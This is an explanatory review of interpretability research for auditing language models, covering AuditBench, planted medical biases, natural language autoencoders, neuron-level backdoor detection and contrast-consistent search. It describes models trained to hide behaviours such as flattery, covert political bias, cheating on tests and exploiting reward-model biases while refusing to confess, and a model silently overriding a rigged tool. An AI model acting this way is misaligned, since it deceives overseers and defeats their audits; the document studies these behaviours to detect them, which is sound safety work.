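The team trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

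The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. In each configuration, the team ran the agent 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs.

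With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box tools in which an auxiliary model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results. The best one had the audited model continue raw text not formatted as a chat, and the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with it. The success rate was 53.2% when the audited model wrote the user's messages and 51.6% with prefilling.

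The SAE tool used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran each audited model on 50 general prompts and recorded the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model removed latents that only concerned grammar or formatting, and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent then received the labels of the remaining latents. The tool helped little on any type of model.

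The SAE did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Among the models trained on documents with the weaker method against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed the agent latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. But prefilling and text completion with an auxiliary model each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. The activation oracle, another white-box tool, succeeded in 14 of 16. It is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

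### Steering the model towards a confession

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent steering vectors made from contrast pairs, such as honest and dishonest responses, and showed it a normal and a steered response to each message. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with ordinary chat. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

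Another steering vector came from pairs of model answers, one opening with words that invite a confession and the other with a bland phrase such as an offer to help. This vector and the activation oracle were the strongest white-box tools, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The other steering vector was the most harmful white-box tool. Both vectors were made with the same contrast-pair method, so the difference in their results came from the choice of contrast.

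The results also depended on how the team had trained the audited models. For models trained on documents with the weaker method of discouraging confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained with the stronger method, the tools were on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

The black-box tools also had limits. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when it continues a document. A real model with an accidental flaw may never have been trained on a description of that flaw. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations using the stronger method, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The advantage of black-box tools over SAEs may therefore be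 smaller in a real audit, though this does not make SAEs more useful.

### Whether the agent is to blame

A tool can provide relevant evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not improve the agent's success rate.

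The team identified several reasons. Agents often failed to use their tools. When they had text completion without the auxiliary model, they never used the tool in two thirds of runs. Misleading evidence also distracted them, as with honesty steering. Finally, they failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For example, on the model that cheats at programming, the SAE surfaced a directly relevant latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model would cheat.

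This gap partly explains the poor SAE result. The agent's model was small, and a more capable one might have seen what the programming latent implied. The SAE tool also always returned results from the same 50 prompts, so an agent that noticed a suspicious answer could not look at the latents active in it. The successful black-box tools had an auxiliary model that wrote new prompts and accepted hints from the agent. Without that help, the same black-box methods did no better than chat, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. A fairer test would give the SAE the same help, by having an auxiliary model write varied prompts, run the SAE on the responses and report the unusual latents.

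But the gap is a poor defence of SAEs as a tool for discovery. If an agent can recognise a latent's relevance only once it knows the answer, the agent did not get its hypothesis from the SAE. A latent's label usually names a topic, such as "competitive programming", but many hidden behaviours are things the model does, such as cheating when the problem is impossible. HypotheSAEs avoids this difficulty by using an outcome, such as clicks, to select the relevant latents. An auditor has no such outcome until someone has noticed the bad behaviour.

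The same agent did better with some other tools, including activation oracles, whose outputs it also had to interpret. So the AuditBench result is good evidence against this way of using the latents, though it does not prove that they lack the necessary information.

### Planted biases in medical models

In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace tested an SAE tool that was better suited to its task. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases. Each model tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatments for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. The training examples contained only the chosen answer, so they did not teach the models how to justify it.

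They audited 163 of these models with an agent based on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. They told the agent that each model answered medical questions and might be biased, and gave it ten of the model's answers to start with. The agent could then write its own test cases. Another language model scored the agent's final description of the bias from 1 to 5, and they averaged the scores from three runs for each model.

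In some configurations the agent also had an SAE, honesty steering or a Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words they make more likely in the output. The SAE read the activations from the medical question and the model's answer. The researchers had relabelled its latents using clinical notes so that the labels would suit medical text.

All three tools helped on the models with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21 on those with the age bias. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model that chose the biased answer mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, and how many times the agent questioned the models when it had no internal tool.

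| Planted bias | Models audited | Biased answers whose reasoning mentions the bias | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 79% | 3.1 |
| Gender | 59 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Age | 43 | 9% | 4.1 |

Even without internal tools, the agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Across all the models, its success correlated closely (0.79) with how often they mentioned the bias. The internal tools therefore helped with the bias that models usually revealed in their reasoning anyway. An auditor would most want help with the age bias, which the models almost never mentioned.

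Internal tools can help or mislead an auditing agent. When one model chose the lowest dose for an Asian patient, the Jacobian lens displayed words such as "ethnicity" and "minimal". With this evidence, the agent identified the bias as underdosing, while the agent without it described only a general tendency towards unsound medicine. On a model with the age bias, the steered response mentioned lithium, although the patient was taking a different drug. In one run, the agent then used its whole budget investigating a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium. It did not test the patient's age in any of its three runs.

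The agent requested SAE results in 61% of the runs where they were available, more often than it used the other tools, so the mixed results are not explained by the agent ignoring the SAE. But it used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had no internal tool. An auditor that used more turns might get different results both with and without an SAE.

Wang and colleagues also warn that clumsy training can damage a model organism and distort tests of interpretability tools. They retrained 80 models from an earlier set with a gentler method, and those whose general abilities improved most tended to become easier to investigate with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words. The pattern varied among their own medical models. The Jacobian lens revealed more about models with the racial bias and better medical accuracy, but less about models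 with the gender bias and better conversational ability. More realistic models would make tests better, but internal tools would not necessarily perform better on them.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE may miss a hidden objective partly because its list of latents is fixed. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced an alternative that describes activations in ordinary language. Kantamneni, who had co-led the comparison of SAEs with probes on 113 tasks, also co-led this work.

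A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first, called the verbaliser, receives an activation *x* and writes a short text *t* about it. The second, called the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *R*(*t*)‖²

Here *R*(*t*) is the reconstructor's output. This is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, except that a text replaces the latent values. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions. The trained NLAs accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

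This loss does not require the text to make sense to a person. The researchers therefore began with copies of the model under study and trained them on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. In some early runs without this step, the verbaliser wrote gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point.

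NLA descriptions are readable, but they often contain false claims about the text they describe. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they check by other means.

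Anthropic used NLAs in this way when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's one apparent clue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and later found such examples.

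In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator-like tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers confirmed this by tracing how SAE latents influenced the answer. They used the NLA to form the hypothesis and the SAE to help check it, which is the reverse of the role Peng and colleagues recommend for SAEs.

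These examples do not show that an NLA finds more than an SAE would. To compare the two directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden objective. They trained an NLA and an SAE on the same general text, without the Oxford documents, and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using the NLA, and without access to training data, the agent could discover that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models. The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

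The NLA had some advantages in this test. It started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about the Oxford study, while the SAE had to learn its dictionary from text that never mentioned the study. An auditor with the model's weights could use the same advantage, so it is legitimate, but it means the two methods differed in more than how they describe activations. The researchers also knew which layer to examine, because earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias there. The SAE used this favourable layer too and still failed. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

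Semantic search remained a strong competitor to the NLA. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the Oxford documents, it often found them almost immediately and the NLA added nothing. The NLA helped when the agent could search all of the training data, because the agent then tended to look in the later data, which did not contain the documents. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found.

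### Explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed

In practice, auditors often begin with a known problem. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme wrote that SAEs had become a valuable tool for characterising important safety behaviours. They said researchers typically find a conversation in which the model does something concerning, then look for the important latents active in it. This is easier than the task in AuditBench, because the auditor knows where to look and only has to explain the behaviour.

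In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal tools improve such explanations. They looked for unexpected behaviours in ordinary models and investigated each with 5 to 15 experiments, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to result from misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

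The researchers then gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and one proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. In some versions of the test, the agent could also make five requests to an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle. All three tools had helped agents in earlier audits of fine-tuned models, but here none of them improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same across two audited models, three families of predictor models, and many attempts to make the tools more useful.

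The tools' output usually included both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but the agent could already see those in the conversation. The output almost never showed how one caused the other. This is a particular problem for SAEs, because a list of active latents shows which concepts are present together, and the auditor has to guess how they are related.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and that anyone able to run the model could have tested for them directly. Real investigations often need to establish what the model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something. A model's internals may contain evidence of this that does not appear in its answer. But the researchers also point out that most published case studies don't compare internal tools with simply reading the conversation, so it is generally unclear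 how much the tools contributed.

The need for white-box tools may grow. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that its written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If written reasoning does become less informative, black-box methods could miss more than they do now. This is a good reason to develop white-box tools, but it supports NLAs and probes as much as SAEs.

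### Individual neurons

The case for training an SAE depends on the idea that a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) challenged this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Earlier in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had also argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described concisely.

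If neurons are readable, an auditor can use them without training a dictionary or losing information in a reconstruction. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the model's activations, so an auditor could use the neuron's activation as a detector and its vector for steering.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons for detecting harmful text and for steering in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons by the texts that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

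To help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. They used several types of model organism, including backdoored models, which misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger, and models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that detect it from the model's weights.

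This approach requires the original version of the model, which the agents in AuditBench did not use. The comparison with trained tools also comes from the work on detection and steering, so it is weak evidence about which tool is best for auditing. A direct test would give the same agent a model's neurons in one condition and its SAE latents in another, with equally good labels and the same freedom to choose prompts.

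## Contrast-consistent search and the case against it

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was an earlier attempt to read what a model believes directly from its activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) because the usual training methods for language models do not aim at truth. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to produce text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect.

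Labels can't solve this problem for questions that people can't answer. The main aim of CCS was therefore to find out what a model takes to be true without using labels or the model's own answers, including when people can't check the result.

The answer to a clear question can't be both "Yes" and "No", so a model that tracks truth should represent the two answers as opposites. Contrast-consistent search looks for any direction with this property. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to have it. If they were right, the search would probably find the direction that represents truth.

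### How the search works

The researcher first turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair, with one version answered "Yes" and the other "No", and records the activations at the last token of each, *x*⁺ for "Yes" and *x*⁻ for "No". One of the two answers is true, but the method has no information about which.

The researcher then normalises the activations. The texts in a pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true, and only the second difference is of interest. The researcher subtracts the average of all the *x*⁺ activations from each *x*⁺, and does the same for *x*⁻. Suppose one number in the activation is always 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No". After the subtraction it is 0 in both cases, so it no longer distinguishes them. A number that depends on truth still differs within pairs, because it is higher for "Yes" in some pairs and higher for "No"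 in others.

The researcher then trains a probe that gives each activation a probability of being true:

*p*(*x*) = *σ*(*w·x* + *a*)

This is a linear probe with one addition, the sigmoid function *σ*, which converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. Instead of using labels, CCS chooses *w* and *a* to minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

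The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. The score for "Yes" is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes".

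Without the confidence term, the probe could be perfectly consistent by giving both answers in every pair a probability of 0.5, which would reveal nothing. With the term, such a pair has a loss of 0.5² = 0.25, five times the loss in the example. The confidence term alone would not be enough either, since a probe could satisfy it by giving both answers a probability of 0, which would make the consistency term 1.

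However, a probe that gives every false statement a high probability is just as consistent as one that does so for every true statement, so the loss does not determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported whichever was more accurate on the test set, so a score could never fall below 50%. They also described a way to decide without labels, though they did not use it in their evaluation. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, the claim that both are true must be false, so whichever side that claim falls on is the false side.

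### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and choosing the right ending for a story. Their main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which takes whichever answer the model itself finds more probable. They calibrated it so that both answers came up equally often. As a ceiling, they trained a probe with labels. The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. These are the accuracies in percent:

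| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS gained four percentage points on average, about a quarter of the gap to the probe trained with labels. More than three fifths of the gain came from T5 alone. Huben (2022) objected early on, in *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, that the headline score was too small. These models are now very old, so the figures matter mainly as history. At the time, it was surprising that a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers could compete at all.

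A small gain on ordinary questions also matters less than how CCS performs when a model's answers are unreliable. To test this, the team put absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

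The team found that correct answers in the prefix had much the same effect as incorrect ones. The prefix may therefore have confused UnifiedQA by being unusual, without leading it to imitate falsehoods, even though the model appeared to have information that its answers didn't reflect. The robustness also depended on which activations the team used. The CCS result came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the output, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

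In another test, the team used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and placed the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before the review. The model's output at the end of the text should then reveal little about the review's sentiment. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this setting. Probes also transferred between tasks, so CCS was not just picking up a quirk of each dataset. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately.

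These results are evidence that some direction related to correct answers is easy to find. But people knew the answers to all the test questions, and on such questions the truth usually matches what a well-informed person would say, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two a probe has found. Burns and colleagues also acknowledged not testing models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test. The case for trusting CCS on questions people can't answer therefore rested mostly on the argument that few features other than truth are consistent in the way CCS requires.

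### A proof that any feature can satisfy the loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this argument fails. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, included Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote DeepMind's post on SAEs.

Their first theorem concerns any feature *h* that is either 0 or 1 for each question, such as the result of a coin toss or whether the question mentions an animal. Suppose a probe has *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The final score is (*h* + *h*) / 2 = *h*, so the probe outputs the arbitrary feature and has the lowest possible loss.

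Two questions are enough to illustrate this. The correct answer to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 2 + 2 = 4?" is "Yes". One probe tracks the truth, and the other tracks whether the question contains a numeral:

| Feature | Question | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Truth | Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Contains a numeral | Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
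| Contains a numeral | Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The second probe is wrong about cats, and swapping its "Yes" and "No" would only make it wrong about the sum instead. Yet its loss is exactly as low as that of the truthful probe. (A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach these values.)

A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into "Yes" and "No", another probe produces that sorting with the same loss. The new probe changes both probabilities *p* to 1 − *p* on every question where the original prediction differs from the desired one. For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the score falls from 0.85 to 0.15.

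This theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards only probabilities near 0, so the swap would lower the loss in this example from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias, so in all their experiments they used a corrected term that also rewards probabilities near 1. With the correction, the loss is 0.02 both before and after the swap.

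The short proofs show that no improvement in the model or the training procedure will make this loss lower for a probe that tracks truth than for one that detects a numeral. A better SAE, by contrast, might still overturn a poor result from the SAE experiments. The proofs do not establish that CCS finds the wrong feature in practice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the arbitrary probes exist in principle, but that a linear probe may be unable to express them and training may not find them.

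### Random words and other people's opinions

To find out what CCS learns in practice, the team ran it on three of the original datasets with three models: T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They compared it with two methods that don't use consistency, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most, and k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. They trained each method 50 times from different random starting points.

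In the first experiment, the unsupervised methods had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The team added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With ordinary prompts, the methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

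A probe that detected only "Shed" would have a high consistency loss, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get the same probability. To get a low loss, the probe has to detect a combination of label and final word, such as "positive" with "Shed" or "negative" with "Banana". A linear probe can do this only if the activations represent the combination along some direction. The correct answer is also a combination, because it depends on whether the label matches the review. The normalisation step removes the effect of the label alone and leaves both combinations in place.

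Real datasets don't contain random words like these, so the second experiment used a more natural prompt. It described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, gave her opinion, which the team had chosen at random, and ended with the question "What do you think?" On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS runs did not split into two groups. Results were similar at every layer the team tried.

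Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have tracked Alice's opinion or may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" was the same in both places. The difference matters for claims about how models represent other people's beliefs, but it matters little to someone who wanted to know about the review, since neither feature is the answer.

The third experiment removed that shortcut. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt included worked examples by another Alice, an anti-capitalist who answers correctly except when the topic is a company. The final question did not state her answer. On questions about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla answered as Alice would, and the rest answered correctly. The probes did well on other topics, so they had not failed in general. Varma (2024) said in *Challenges With Unsupervised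 LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the work, that he particularly liked this example.

This experiment comes closest to testing the real worry, that a method might report what some character believes instead of what the model knows. Its results are also the least consistent. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer about companies. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on all topics. On plain T5, the CCS probes seem mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company, whether or not Alice's politics were included.

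The last test added no distraction. The team used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tried three reasonable prompts. In the first, they only asked whether an answer was true. In the second, they began by telling the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and in the third they gave the same instructions to a fictional Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the first prompt and better with the other two, though the differences were less systematic on the other models. A researcher with labels could pick the best prompt, but the method's main aim was to work without labels.

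### Whether a model's biases might still favour truth

Defenders of CCS can accept the proofs and still argue that the method works in practice because of which probes training tends to find. Many probes may have a low loss, but a linear probe can use only features that the activations represent as directions, and training tends to find the most prominent of these. If truth is usually prominent, CCS will usually find it. The original accuracy figures and the transfer between tasks support this argument. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) also supports it, reporting that middle-layer probes, including unsupervised ones, generalised from truthful contexts to untruthful ones.

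The experiments on Chinchilla partly support the defenders. With ordinary prompts about film reviews, the correct answer was prominent enough for simple methods to find. But adding one word or sentence was enough to make another feature more prominent, so training tends to find whatever is most prominent, which may or may not be truth. A user can't tell from the loss whether the probe has found truth. Checking the probe against known answers helps only if the same feature stays most prominent on the questions nobody can answer.

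Defenders can also object that the distractions were heavy-handed. The results on T5-FLAN-XXL partly support this objection. The model resisted the random words better, and the team repeated Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training made it more robust. If so, today's chatbots might be harder to distract than Chinchilla, which had no such training. However, some CCS runs on T5-FLAN-XXL still found the random words. Real data can also contain strong patterns that nobody planted, like the question marks that DeepMind's team later found in only one half of its own data on harmful requests.

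Some of the instability may come from how Farquhar and colleagues reported their results. They reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Where the runs split into two groups, choosing by loss might have selected a truthful one, although the theorems give no reason to expect this. Choosing by loss would not have helped with Alice's stated opinion on Chinchilla, because those runs did not split.

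Burns also replied that a model will have only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them all and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be long. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would be consistent in the same way. For the same reason, they doubt that more consistency conditions would solve the problem. They call this speculation, and their experiments involved only one character at a time. But they cite Fabien Roger, who built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy.

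Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found problems without adding any characters. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, they tested CCS and a method that uses labels, and reported that both fail to generalise in very basic ways. They argued that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models do have beliefs. Labels therefore don't automatically solve the problem, and Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point. People can label what they think is true, but not what only the model knows.

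### What was refuted and what was left

The proofs show that consistency under negation is not enough to single out a model's knowledge. Together with the experiments, they also remove the main reason for trusting CCS on questions that humans can't check, which are the questions it was designed for. They do not refute the finding that a direction separating right from wrong answers is often easy to find without labels on simple tasks, which Farquhar and colleagues reproduced with their ordinary prompts.

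The contrast pairs also survived the criticism. Although PCA does not use consistency, it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, which suggests that the pairs accounted for most of CCS's results. Farquhar and colleagues, whose paper refuted the rest of the method, wrote in their conclusion that constructing contrastive activations "may still serve as a useful interpretability tool".

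Researchers also kept pursuing the original aim. Burns later worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on a different algorithm for drawing skills out of a model without labels, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. It was competitive with training on human labels on tasks involving common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. However, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that no technique they tested was reliable under more realistic conditions.

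## Contrast pairs in representation engineering

CCS combines contrast pairs with a consistency loss, and Burns and colleagues had already measured how much the loss adds by testing two variants without it. Both variants used the same pairs and normalisation, then subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation to get one difference per question. One applied PCA to these differences and predicted "Yes" or "No" based on which side of zero each difference fell. The other looked for a direction along which the differences form two clusters.

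Across the same five models as before, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy and the clustering variant 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. PCA therefore reached about 98% of CCS's accuracy, though that ratio somewhat overstates how well it did, because guessing scores 50%. CCS gained four points over calibrated zero-shot prompting, and PCA gained 2.9, nearly three quarters as much. On T0, which the averages again leave out, PCA did much worse than CCS (65.3% against 77.6%), but the clustering variant did slightly better than CCS.

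Some of the remaining gap may come from the offset that CCS learns rather than from its loss. The offset moves the boundary between "Yes" and "No", while the PCA variant always puts the boundary at zero. The exact form of the loss doesn't seem to matter much. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues used a different loss and got a probe with very similar weights. They also found tentative evidence that their loss did better than the original with another setting.

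There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. For any direction *w*, let *s*⁺ = *w·x*⁺ and *s*⁻ = *w·x*⁻ be the scores of the two normalised activations in a pair. PCA picks the direction with the largest average of

(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)² = (*s*⁺)² + (*s*⁻)² − 2*s*⁺*s*⁻

The first two terms are large when both scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So subtracting the activations in a pair already builds in a rough version of the loss's confidence and consistency conditions. It also leaves PCA with the same weakness, since a prominent feature other than truth can satisfy both conditions, as "Banana" and "Shed" did on Chinchilla.

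All three methods use contrast pairs, so this comparison tests only the consistency loss. Testing the loss without the pairs is impossible because the loss compares the two members of a pair. The results show that a researcher who has the pairs can drop the consistency loss with little effect on performance.

### Reading honesty from paired instructions

Representation engineering means reading and changing a model's behaviour through directions in its activations. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the field and gave it a standard procedure, which also uses pairs, subtraction and PCA. To find a direction for honesty, they gave the model each of a set of true statements twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They recorded the activations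 at each token of the statement, so the two activations in a pair came from the same words and differed only because of the instruction.

Zou and colleagues then subtracted one activation from the other, reversed the sign of every second difference, and applied PCA. The sign reversal matters because PCA normally subtracts the average first. If every difference pointed from dishonest to honest, subtracting the average would remove much of the honesty direction. With alternating signs, the average is close to zero and honesty becomes a major source of variation. They call the leading component *v* the reading vector, and 5 to 128 pairs are typically enough to find it. The honesty score of a new activation *x* is *v·x*.

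For concepts such as truthfulness, they used looser pairs. They put each question and answer into a prompt that asked the model to consider how truthful the answer was, then paired the examples at random. The two examples in a pair can differ in topic, wording and length as well as in truth. The researchers found that random pairs often work well, but that a small fraction of runs may do much worse because PCA picks up a superficial difference. They found the direction without labels, but used some labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

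The honesty vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy on new examples. It could be detecting honesty, or only which instruction the model had been given. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried situations without either instruction. In one, a student had thrown out the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. Their detector, which added up scores from 20 middle layers, responded more strongly when the model lied about the grade. But it also responded when the model told the truth and remarked that it would be tempting to say otherwise. Zou and colleagues took this to mean that the detector picks up activity associated with lying. A detector for the topic of lying would behave the same way. They left a thorough evaluation to later research.

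On the hardest version of TruthfulQA, three sizes of Llama 2 averaged 32.3% when the researchers took the answer to which each model assigned the highest probability. The reading method averaged between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples the researchers used to find the direction. However, prompting the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, which requires no access to activations, reached 47.2%, about half of the improvement.

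Adding the reading vector to the activations also changed the answers, raising the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. Telling the model to be truthful did not help. Accuracy reached 54.0% when the researchers instead ran each question with a truthful and an untruthful instruction and added the difference between the two resulting activations. This method needs more than three times as much computation per answer.

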